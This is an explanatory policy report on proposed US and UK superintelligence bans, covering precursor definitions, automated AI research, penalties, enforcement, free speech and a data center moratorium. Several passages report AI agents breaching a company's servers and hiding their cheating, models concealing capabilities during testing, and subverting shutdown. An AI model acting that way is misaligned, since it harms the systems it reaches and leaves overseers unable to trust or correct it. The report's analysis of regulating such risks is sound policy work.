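A precursor is something a bill restricts because it is a step toward superintelligence. The Sanders-Casar bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI for what tomorrow's AI might do* (2026), an opinion article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill lists six, starting with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

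Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of the characteristics, even if only the company's own staff used it. How many systems this would ban depends heavily on how much ability counts as displaying a characteristic. For example, a model that bluffs in poker deceives humans, though the sponsors presumably mean more serious deception.

ControlAI's draft divides precursors into resources, skills and accelerants, and treats each differently.

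The draft defines resources as measurable inputs that are essential to building superintelligence. Section 4 requires the responsible minister to list compute as a resource and lets the minister add others. The main suppliers must record who receives these resources, how much they receive and, if the suppliers know it, for what purpose, but the draft does not ban the resources themselves.

Skills are abilities whose growth suggests that a system is getting closer to superintelligence. Under section 5 the minister must list four:

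- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into actions that cause serious harm
- acquiring enough money to pay for infrastructure, staff or other resources
- developing high-risk technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots

A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use that skill "independently". Use still counts as independent if a person's involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", or if the person only carries out the system's directions. A model that helps a skilled hacker would not meet the test if the hacker remained in charge of each important step. Under the American list, by contrast, helping somebody else design a weapon is enough.

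The UK draft forbids work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a skill, and requires developers to take precautions against causing one by accident. It, too, doesn't ban a model merely for having the skill. Under section 13, an improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI, using the evidence reasonably available at the time, would see "a meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. The minister may set numerical thresholds, but a court could treat them only as evidence, not as conclusive proof.

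Accelerants are research aims that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. Section 6 requires the minister to list automated AI research as an accelerant, including choosing hypotheses, training models, producing their training data and designing AI chips. Section 14 makes it an offence to pursue this research intentionally. Research counts as automated only if the AI acts with "material autonomy", meaning it determines or strongly influences the work's aims or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

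That condition may have a loophole, because section 5 disregards nominal human involvement but section 6 has no equivalent wording. A company might therefore argue that its research is legal because an engineer approves each stage, even if the engineer hardly reads the plans. The draft also has some faulty cross-references, including one that makes the definition of material autonomy refer to itself. These are easy to correct, but they would need correcting before a court relied on them.

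Section 6 is still more precise than anything in the Sanders-Casar bill on the same subject. In an interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the new Congress and thought it might attract some Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the existing bill, which, as Reason points out, uses the term only once and does not define it. The closest the bill comes to a definition is the characteristic about automating or greatly accelerating research, which does not distinguish between an AI that runs a research program and an AI that writes code for the people running one.

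### A leading model under each definition

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because its abilities are so uneven. Axios reported that OpenAI released it on September 3, the day Sanders announced the bill. It scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives its score as about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's.

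The table applies each definition to Astra as if the proposal were already law. The classifications are judgments based on these results and the reported wording.

| Definition | Status of GPT-6 Astra | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar summary: "match or exceed" humans | Uncertain | The new federal department, then the courts |
| Sanders-Casar bill: "exceeds" humans | Probably not banned | The department, then the courts |
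| Sanders-Casar bill: able to destroy or disempower humanity | Probably not banned | The department, then the courts |
| Sanders-Casar bill: precursor characteristics | Probably banned | The department, then the courts |
| Sanders-Casar bill: 10²⁵ operations | Almost certainly "advanced AI", so further development would pause | The department, using training records |
| S. 2938: more than 10²⁶ operations | Very probably subject to testing, but not banned | The Energy Department, using training records |
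| S. 2938: superintelligence | Probably outside the definition, which bans nothing | The Energy Department, in its advice to Congress |
| UK draft: section 3 | Uncertain | A jury, after hearing experts |
| UK draft: skills and accelerants | Legal to run for most purposes, but some work to improve it would be a crime | A minister through regulations, then a jury |

Under a "match or exceed" standard, a prosecutor could argue that mathematics, programming and the other fields in which Astra equals most people make up a broad range. Brockman's remark that the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence would make OpenAI's defense harder. The company could reply that Astra failed to match a professional on about four out of five freelance projects.

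That reply is stronger if the law requires a system to exceed humans in most domains. It isn't decisive, because the index compares AI with professionals, and most adults would presumably fail at most of the projects too. The answer could also change quickly. The Anthropic announcement gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. A model that scored above 50% would match professionals on most of the index's projects but might not exceed them on any, so the choice between "match" and "exceed" could soon decide whether a real product is legal.

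No benchmark measures the ability to disempower humanity. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents took control of one company's servers, which is serious but very far from defeating a government. It is harder to rule out that a system falls under Section 3 of the UK draft, because a sufficiently good hacking system might be able to damage national security by itself. A regulator might act on OpenAI's judgment that Astra could be at the "critical" level of hacking, but a criminal jury would need proof that the ability existed.

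*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an August article on ControlAI's blog, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for deciding whether its models had reached dangerous thresholds. If a law relied on companies to assess their own models, its effectiveness would depend on the quality of the teams doing the assessments.

The Sanders-Casar precursor list gives the clearest result. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. Axios adds that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating, which is relevant to the characteristic of deceiving humans. If the sponsors are right about current models, Astra would already be illegal under their bill, even though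 it probably doesn't meet the bill's main definition of superintelligence.

The UK draft would treat Astra in almost the opposite way. Unless Astra met the criteria in section 3, OpenAI could keep offering it in Britain despite its hacking ability, because operating a model with a precursor skill is not an offence. It would be an offence, however, to train a successor to hack better or to have Astra run AI research without a person approving each stage.

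### Too vague or too late

Critics argue that people cannot obey a law when they can't tell what it forbids. Reason makes this objection to the words "could lead to" and "greatly accelerate". In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling meets the "greatly accelerate" standard. In a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra acknowledged for the UK government that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around superintelligence, but added that the possibility must be taken seriously.

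American courts can strike down a criminal law for vagueness. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a sentencing rule that made judges estimate how dangerous an imagined typical version of a crime would be, but it did not object in general to laws that depend on whether someone's actual conduct created a substantial risk. By that reasoning, the words in the Sanders-Casar bill most vulnerable to a vagueness challenge are "could lead to", because they require a guess about a future system. The listed ability to hack into computers is less vulnerable, since evaluators can test an existing model for it.

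Reason's other complaint, that the bill would outlaw models already in use, concerns its breadth rather than its clarity. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The bill also lets companies receive charters to build and sell advanced AI, which would be pointless if the precursor list permanently banned every such model. The two provisions may be compatible, because the September 3 summary says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A developer could then keep a model legal by removing its ability to hack.

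That may be difficult without damaging the rest of the model, because finding flaws in a program to fix them takes much the same skill as finding them to exploit. To account for this overlap, the UK draft would require its regulations to cover abilities that are likely to produce "transferable gains" in precursor skills, even if they are not precursor skills themselves. This makes sense technically, but it could extend the restrictions to ordinary programming ability, which is one of the main things AI companies sell.

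People who fear superintelligence most worry instead that a narrow definition would fail to stop dangerous systems. A ban that applies only to systems able to defeat the police and the army may be unenforceable by the time it applies. A comparison with average performance across many fields could miss a model that was extremely dangerous in one field and mediocre in the rest. A model could also look safer than it was by hiding its capabilities from humans during testing, which S. 2938 includes in its definition of "scheming behavior".

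This is a strong argument for some kind of precursor rule, and it explains why ControlAI's draft has one despite its narrow main definition. But it doesn't justify every item such a rule might list. The argument is strongest for automated AI research, which could directly shorten the time left to react. It is less convincing for deception unless the law sets a threshold, because even weak models can mislead people.

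Supporters of a ban can also reply that laws often regulate categories that only experts can recognize. Under the Federal Analogue Act, US courts can treat a new chemical as an illegal drug if its structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of a banned one, and expert witnesses argue about similarity at trial. Congress chose the loose wording so that chemists couldn't evade the law by changing a molecule slightly. An AI company could similarly adjust a model to stay just below a fixed benchmark score.

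California already uses a judgment of this kind for AI. Its law on frontier models, reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a "catastrophic risk" as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars in damage. The law sets numerical thresholds for the harm, but somebody still has to judge whether the risk is foreseeable and material.

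The comparison with California is limited because its law mainly requires companies to publish and report information, and no one goes to prison for getting the definition wrong. The drug law is a closer match, but in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove what the defendant knew about the substance, and it treated this requirement as an answer to the vagueness complaint. The Sanders-Casar bill and the UK draft both cover reckless conduct, so a researcher could commit a crime without knowing that a model would meet the legal definition. Chemists can also examine a molecule before anyone sells it, while AI researchers often discover a model's abilities only after training.

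Letting developers ask for a ruling before they build would remove much of the unfairness. Roll Call reports that under the Sanders-Casar bill, companies would submit plans to the new department before development and obtain its approval before public release. The department's experts could then settle doubtful cases in advance, and a company that followed their advice would be in a much better position than one that had to interpret "could lead to" alone. But according to Stan, the pause would begin immediately. Until the department was running, developers would have to work out on their own which systems were illegal.

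## How an outright ban would be enforced

A developer who misjudged what was illegal could go to prison under either of the two bills that would ban superintelligence. The Sanders-Casar bill would create a department to license advanced AI companies and review their models before release. ControlAI's UK draft relies on criminal prosecution, backed by inspections and records from compute suppliers, and has no licensing system.

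| Part | Sanders-Casar bill | ControlAI's UK draft |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The Home Secretary, or a public body the Home Secretary chooses |
| General pause | Yes, from 10²⁵ operations | No, but the Home Secretary could stop individual developers |
| Approval before release | Required | Not required |
| Steps toward superintelligence | Bans systems with any precursor characteristic | Bans work to improve precursor skills, and automated AI research |
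| Longest prison term | 20 years | Life |
| Penalty for companies | "Corporate death penalty" | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines |
| Banned systems | Destruction under the department's supervision | Forfeiture and destruction by court order |

### The ban, the pause and the charters

The American ban on precursor systems covers funding and possession, so an investor could not pay for a forbidden training run, and a company could not keep a dangerous model for its own research, even if it promised never to release it. A university that stored a copy to study the danger would also break the ban, so safety researchers would need an exemption.

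The separate pause would apply to advanced models with or without a precursor characteristic. Stan reports that after the pause ended, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Each model would also need the pre-development plan and release approval that Roll Call describes. A board of experts would advise the department on technical questions.

Reviewing a developer's plan would let officials object before a dangerous model exists, but the developer can only predict what the model will be able to do. The release review would examine the finished model, but by then someone could steal it or employees could misuse it. The ban on using precursor systems internally would partly address these risks, but only if the company tests the model early enough to notice a forbidden ability.

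According to Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, the department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Developers can train a model to refuse to hack, but this often leaves the ability in place, and a fairly small amount of further training can make it usable again. The department would have to decide whether a model that refuses to hack has lost the ability to do so. The summary requires superintelligence itself to be destroyed. Officials would have to find every backup, including any in other countries, which would be harder than deleting the files.

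In the UK, ControlAI's draft would require developers to take precautions set by the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and security. For example, they would have to filter out training data likely to improve a precursor skill. They would not need permission to train or release a model. Before making these rules, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which dangers each precaution addresses and why the rules go no further than necessary.

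The nearest British equivalent to the American pause is the emergency direction in section 29. If a precursor skill in a company's system approached a level that posed a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary could order the company to stop work for up to six months, even if it had broken no rule. The Home Secretary could renew the order after giving Parliament the reasons. The draft provides no appeal, so a company that disagreed would have to seek judicial review.

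### The text of Sobel's bill

Good but incomplete evidence suggests that Alex Sobel's bill follows this draft. Before he introduced the bill, ControlAI wrote that supportive lawmakers would soon bring its draft to Parliament. The bill's stated purpose repeats the draft's opening words, and its reported definition of superintelligence is nearly identical to the draft's. ControlAI called its text the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, while Sobel's title omits "Security". Sobel did not have to publish a full text when he introduced the bill, so its offences and penalties may differ from those in ControlAI's draft.

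### Intentional and reckless development

Section 7 of the UK draft makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop superintelligence or "facilitate" its development. Work designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill automatically counts as facilitating, and so does automated AI research. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone wanted to build superintelligence. A London security firm that trained a model to break into networks by itself, so that clients could find their weak points, could commit the offence. The firm could not defend itself by showing that the work had benefits, followed a voluntary safety code or was a small part of other research.

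The same section covers people who disregard the risk that their work will develop or facilitate superintelligence. Section 8 sets out how a court would decide whether they were reckless. Suppose a company trains a model to write better software, and tests then show that it has also become much better at hacking:

1. An expert gives evidence that the improvement in hacking is material.
2. The court presumes from this that the work carried a substantial risk of facilitating superintelligence.
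3. Prosecutors must still show that the company failed to give the risk due consideration, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.
4. If the company had ignored a required precaution connected with the risk, that failure would be enough to prove recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The presumption makes the prosecutor's job much easier, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own training. It also encourages judging companies in hindsight, because if two companies did the same work with the same care, the presumption would apply only to the one whose model happened to learn to hack. Section 8 does not specify whether a defendant may rebut the presumption, although a court would probably allow this in a case that could end in a life sentence.

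The draft also defines recklessness more broadly than English courts normally do. Since a House of Lords ruling in 2003, those courts have generally treated people as reckless only if they were aware of the risk. Under section 8, people who never thought about the risk could be guilty if a reasonable person in their position would have considered it and stopped.

The American bill also punishes reckless violations, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). American criminal law usually defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Under that definition, prosecutors would need to show what the company's staff knew, perhaps from test results or internal warnings. They could also use the companies' public promises as evidence that executives understood the danger. According to the Office of Sen.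 Bernie Sanders, Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Sanders and Casar present their bill as a way to hold the companies to these promises.

If liability depends on what a company knew, companies have an incentive to run fewer safety tests, because the results could be used as evidence against them. The UK draft avoids this problem by punishing a failure to consider the risk. The American department could address it by making thorough testing a condition of every charter.

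### The ban on automated research in practice

Section 14 of the UK draft bans automated AI research outright, so prosecutors would not have to show that a particular project was dangerous. The offence depends on "material autonomy", and mainly on whether a person approved each important stage in advance. The table applies this test to some typical uses of AI in research.

| Activity | Likely status under the UK draft |
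|---|---|
| An engineer asks a model for training code, checks it and runs it | Legal, because the engineer controls the aims and methods |
| A researcher approves an experiment and an agent runs it overnight | Legal if the approved plan covers every important stage |
| A model grades another model's answers using rules that people wrote | Probably legal, because people specified the method |
| Agents choose hypotheses and run experiments, and people read the results afterwards | A crime |

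London-based Google DeepMind described a harder case in 2025. Its AlphaEvolve agent wrote and improved computer programs, and people specified the scoring method used to select the best ones. One result cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The legality of this work would depend on whether an important stage meant the whole search, which a person had approved, or each new round of programs.

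The draft defines automated research as an "objective", so people might commit the offence by working toward it before any automated researcher existed. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Announcing this goal would not be a crime, but staff in OpenAI's London office who worked on it could risk prosecution.

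By 2026, the leading companies were saying openly that AI was helping to build its successors. Those statements and METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic would not settle a British case, because legality would depend on whether people approved every stage of the research, not on how much AI sped it up. Doubling the speed of research would be legal with that approval, while a much smaller gain from unsupervised agents could be a crime.

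The American bill bans systems that have the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, so human approval would make no difference. A model with that capacity would be illegal even if its owner never used it for AI research. Lawyers could argue over the word "greatly", but Reason notes that "automate" has no such qualifier. If the sponsors are right about what current models can do, the bill would ban the leading companies' main research tools.

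The UK version is less strict, but it would still restrict some safety work. Its list of automated research includes devising "evaluation methods", so an agent that invented its own tests for dangerous behavior could fall under the ban. Researchers could stay within the law by approving each stage, but they would lose much of the speed that makes such agents useful. Most of the act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, but the draft sets no start date for the ban on automated research, which would also need regulations from the Home Secretary.

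### Prison terms and personal liability

The American penalties include up to 20 years in prison "in some cases", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Sanders and Casar compared this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The most direct equivalent is harsher, as US law sets a minimum of 25 years for knowingly helping to develop an atomic weapon without authority. The maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons program is also 20 years.

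Under the UK draft, building superintelligence and automating AI research would each carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Judges would have to consider the offender's seniority, any steps taken to reduce the risk and any cooperation with the authorities, so a junior engineer would presumably receive a much shorter sentence than a chief executive.

Junior staff could still be guilty. Under section 22, anyone who is partly responsible for a company's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, counts as having committed it too. To escape conviction, a person would have to show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. That would be hard for anyone at a company that shares its models' hacking scores with staff. British courts might soften the rule.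 In 2004, the House of Lords read a similar clause in a terrorism law as requiring the accused only to produce some evidence for the defence, which prosecutors then had to disprove.

To encourage reporting, the draft would also give the Home Secretary six months from Royal Assent to create two schemes, one to protect whistleblowers and one to protect people who report accidents, provided they had taken the required precautions. Because the offences would begin after three months, developers could be at risk of prosecution for up to three months without either protection.

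### Fines, forfeiture and the corporate death penalty

A company convicted of building superintelligence in the UK could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for the previous year. The court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For a company with a turnover of £36.5 billion, or £100 million a day, the basic fine could reach £3.65 billion and the extra fine £5 million a day. After 90 days, the total could reach £4.1 billion, including £450 million in daily fines.

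These fines are large, but they depend on a company's turnover. The basic maximum would be £18 million for any company with a turnover below £180 million. A start-up that had raised billions of pounds but had nothing to sell could easily pay that, so the threat of prison for its executives would be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

The court would also have to confiscate whatever was used to develop the system, including model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), training data, code, hardware and research records, and order it destroyed unless it was needed as evidence. This rule covers items used in or produced by the development of superintelligence, so a company convicted only of automating research might argue that its data center was not used for that. A drafting error would also leave the fine for ignoring precautions without effect, because section 20 attaches the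 fine to section 13(7), while the offence is in section 13(9).

The American bill's sponsors want companies to face the "corporate death penalty", which their September 3 summary does not define. The phrase normally means dissolving a company by revoking its charter. In the US, this is mainly a matter for the states. Many large companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that has abused its powers.

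If a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, federal law requires the bank's regulator to begin proceedings that could end with the bank losing its federal charter. The charters in the Sanders-Casar bill could work similarly. The department could presumably end Google's work on advanced AI by withdrawing its charter, without closing its search engine or email service. Dissolving the whole company would be much harsher and would harm many employees and customers who had nothing to do with the crime.

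Dissolution is also hard to reverse. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. A court would take a similar risk if it dissolved an AI company over a disputed reading of "could lead to" superintelligence. Dissolution alone would not remove the danger either. A dissolved company normally sells its assets to pay its debts, and a banned model could be one of the most valuable assets, so the department would have to seize or destroy the model first.

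### Secret training

A frontier training run is hard to hide completely, because it needs a large data center and many people. The UK draft would therefore create a public register of compute suppliers, starting with those that provide the largest share of the country's capacity. Registered suppliers would regularly report their total capacity and identify any customer who used more than a set proportion of it. Every supplier, registered or not, would have to tell the government if it suspected a customer of using compute to commit an offence, much as banks must report suspected money laundering.

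The system would work less well for a company that trained in its own data center, because it might have no outside customers to list. The company would still have to report its capacity if the Home Secretary put it on the register. Automated research would be even harder to detect. A cloud company may know how many chips a customer rents without knowing whether the customer's AI agents are testing new training methods or answering emails.

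Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and test any AI system they found there. They could also forbid the company to watch or record the tests, which would make it harder for the company to train a model to pass the next inspection. The Home Secretary could authorize a visit to any premises on reasonable suspicion of illegal development or automated research. Anyone who obstructed an inspector could face two years in prison.

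Even honest companies may not know what their systems are doing. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders emphasized that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' breach in July. Inspectors who visited occasionally would probably take longer to discover a breach unless they had continuous access to the company's logs.

Insiders might therefore be the best source of information. A company planning a secret training run would need many skilled employees to keep quiet, and some of them support a ban. Fortune quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking personally, as expecting an "existential catastrophe" if AI development continues on its current path. People who believe that have a strong reason to report a violation. Relying on insiders works best against large commercial projects and much less well against a small group whose members all want to break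 the law.

### Work abroad and open-weight models

The UK draft applies only when a substantial part of the work takes place in the UK. A London team could not avoid it by renting chips in Norway, because designing and managing a training run count as part of the work. An executive in California who directed illegal research in London could also commit an offence. But if a company moved both its researchers and its computing abroad, its work would be legal under the draft, even if the resulting system threatened British security.

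An American ban would affect more of the industry, because most of the leading companies are based in the US. American courts normally assume that a federal law does not apply abroad unless Congress has made clear that it does, so the ban's reach overseas would depend heavily on its wording. The ban on funding would at least make it difficult for American investors to finance a replacement project elsewhere. The sponsors also want to use export controls, which could deny chips to such a project.

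Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a reasonable case for regulation, but it does not address the worry that development would continue in other countries. Supporters can respond better to that worry by pointing out that moving abroad could delay a company's work by years, because it would have to persuade its researchers to emigrate and find enough chips and electricity for them. ControlAI accepts that a national law is not enough and describes its draft as "a first step toward an international agreement".

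Open-weight models are harder to control, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. If such a model had one of the American bill's precursor characteristics, everyone in the US with a copy would possess a banned system. Few would know enough about its abilities to count as reckless, so most would probably be safe from prosecution, but the copies would remain in use. A British court could order the destruction of "any copy, derivative, or backup" but would have no way to enforce the order on foreign computers.

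Under the UK draft, a British hobbyist could legally possess a downloaded model but would commit an offence by retraining it to hack significantly better. The maximum sentence would, in theory, be life imprisonment. Publishing a model's weights in the UK could also count as facilitating superintelligence if the publisher was reckless about what others would do with them. A developer who published the weights in China would commit no offence under the draft, even though anyone in the UK could download them.

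A ban would therefore have to work mostly before a model's weights are published. This is plausible because training the most capable open-weight models still takes a great deal of compute, which only a limited number of organizations can afford. However, those organizations would have to be in countries that enforce the ban.

### Free speech and other constitutional objections

AI companies would almost certainly challenge an American ban on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court that covers California struck down export licensing rules for encryption code, partly because officials could delay publication indefinitely without clear criteria. The court later withdrew that opinion to reconsider the case and never issued a new one, so it isn't binding.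 In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

The government can sometimes restrict code even when it is protected as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges reasoned that the law targeted what the program did when somebody ran it, not any idea it expressed. The government can usually defend such a law if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

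By that standard, most of the Sanders-Casar bill looks defensible. It targets what AI systems can do, and preventing a catastrophe is an important purpose. Model weights also have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because they consist of billions or trillions of numbers that nobody can read as an expression of ideas. The Supreme Court has deferred to Congress on future security risks before. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, largely because of what China might do with users' data.

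Some parts would be more vulnerable. Deceiving humans, one of the precursor characteristics, concerns the words a system produces, so a judge might see a rule against it as regulating the content of speech. The requirement for approval before release could face the objection raised in *Bernstein* if the department had no deadlines or clear criteria. Congress could reduce that risk by setting both and giving companies a quick way to appeal.

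The law protects scientific research less than scientific publication. The Supreme Court has never recognized a general right to carry out experiments, and the government already restricts laboratory work with dangerous germs. Stopping researchers from publishing a method for building superintelligence would be much harder to justify. In 1979, a federal judge did temporarily block a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A ban would be easier to defend in court if it covered building superintelligence but not publishing research about it.

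Companies could also demand compensation for models they had to destroy. They would have a difficult case, because in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed a brewer nothing when its ban on alcohol made his brewery nearly worthless. Their claim would be stronger if the government took data centers they could still use legally. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for something that was legal when they did it. The ban on possession avoids this problem, because keeping a banned model after the law took effect would be a new act. A fair law would still give owners time to hand over or delete their models.

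## Pausing AI by stopping data center construction

Lawmakers could also slow AI by stopping companies from building more of the data centers that advanced models need. This would not require them to define superintelligence or police research, and it would be much easier to enforce, because it is hard to hide the construction of a data center that will use as much electricity as a city. But a halt on construction would also delay data centers meant for harmless services, and companies could still train any model that their existing data centers can handle.

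On March 25, 2026, six months before he unveiled the superintelligence ban, Sanders introduced S. 4214, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. He said the bill was meant to slow AI's advance and give Congress time to debate guardrails, according to *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

### The clauses of S. 4214

The findings at the start of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) are mostly about AI. They quote industry leaders and scientists on job losses, mass surveillance and human extinction, and include passages from the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement. Only one finding describes a data center, which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is building in Louisiana.

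The moratorium covers a site that meets either of two tests. The first covers sites used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. The second covers sites that have a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and that either supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack (a cabinet of computers) or use liquid cooling. The second test doesn't mention AI, so a large scientific supercomputer could meet it. Neighboring buildings under common control count as one site, so a company can't avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into small buildings.

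From the day the bill became law, construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed". Builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites and could not start new ones. Existing data centers could keep running, but only with the equipment they had. The bill does not define upgrading, but its definition of a data center includes server racks, so replacing old racks with faster ones would probably count. If it didn't, companies could keep adding computing power inside buildings they already owned.

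The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- federal officials review and approve AI products before release, to make sure they are safe and effective
- workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent AI from displacing jobs and spread the companies' wealth
- new data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only if the affected communities agree

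One of these laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. Even a perfect AI safety law would not end it if data centers could still raise electricity bills. However, no Congress can bind a later one, so a future majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions.

The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every site's energy, water, emissions, noise and jobs. It could use subpoenas, written questions and inspections to check compliance, and could make future permits depend on that compliance. The bill contains no fines or prison terms, so the government would probably need a court order to stop a company that kept building.

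A separate clause would stop companies from using American hardware to build replacement data centers abroad. It would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, and of computers and networking equipment that contain them, for use in AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover jobs and electricity bills as well as safety, so probably no country would qualify at first, and the ban would apply to Britain and Japan as well as China. The export ban has no end date, so it could outlast the moratorium at home.

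### The 20-megawatt threshold in practice

The bill's 20-megawatt threshold is enough for 1,000 racks at its minimum of 20 kilowatts each. Racks built for AI draw far more power. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 AI chips, needs about 120 kilowatts, so about 167 of these racks would reach the threshold. The actual number would be a little lower because cooling also uses power, and lower still for newer racks, which draw more.

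The largest sites under construction far exceed the bill's 20-megawatt threshold. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) lists 40 campuses due for delivery in 2027, with a combined capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. Its authors work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers. The average campus on the list would use about 600 megawatts, 30 times the threshold.

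The table compares the two sizes, assuming that both use GB200 racks, that all the power goes to the racks and that the chips sustain 40% of their peak speed during training.

| | Site at the threshold | Average large campus |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 megawatts | 600 megawatts |
| Racks | 167 | 5,000 |
| AI chips | 12,000 | 360,000 |
| Time to perform 10²⁵ operations | 10 days | 8 hours |
| Time to perform 10²⁶ operations | 3 months | 3 days |

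Even a site at the threshold could do enough training in ten days to fall under the pause in Sanders's later bill. The threshold therefore covers any single site that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

### The effect on frontier training

Halting construction would not stop companies from training better models, because they would keep their existing computing power. Companies have already used finished sites in Texas, Indiana and Georgia to produce models such as GPT-6, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran on hardware that S. 4214 would have left in operation.

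The halt would mainly affect growth. SemiAnalysis expects the world to add about 50 gigawatts of data centers in 2027, roughly as much as it had built by the end of 2024. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) puts 33.8 gigawatts of the 2027 total in the 20 American states with the most, and reports that builders had already started on about three-quarters of it. A federal halt would strand those projects, about 25 gigawatts, and block most of the 62.2 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects the US to add in 2028.

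The computing power used to train the most advanced AI models doubles roughly every six months. If companies changed nothing else, a one-year halt in data center construction would leave the largest training runs at about a quarter of the size they would otherwise have reached.

Companies could still develop more capable AI without new data centers. A company that used a fifth of its chips for its largest training run could quadruple the size of that run, but it would have to give up most of the computing it used for customers and smaller experiments. Better algorithms would also let companies do more with the chips they had. S. 4214 does not restrict the use of AI to find such algorithms, although that research needs chips too.

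Building data centers abroad would be hard if the export ban worked. About a third of the capacity due in 2027 is outside the 20 leading American states, and most of it presumably depends on American-designed chips. Manufacturers in Taiwan make most of these chips, so the ban would be weak unless it also covered foreign-made chips based on American technology, as existing export rules sometimes do. China could keep building with its own chips and any American ones it already had.

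Halting construction would probably have little effect in the first few months and a large effect after a year or two. It is therefore a poor response to an immediate danger, but a plausible way to gain time if lawmakers act early. The amount of time gained is very uncertain because nobody knows how far better algorithms could make up for the missing chips.

### Objections and progress in Congress

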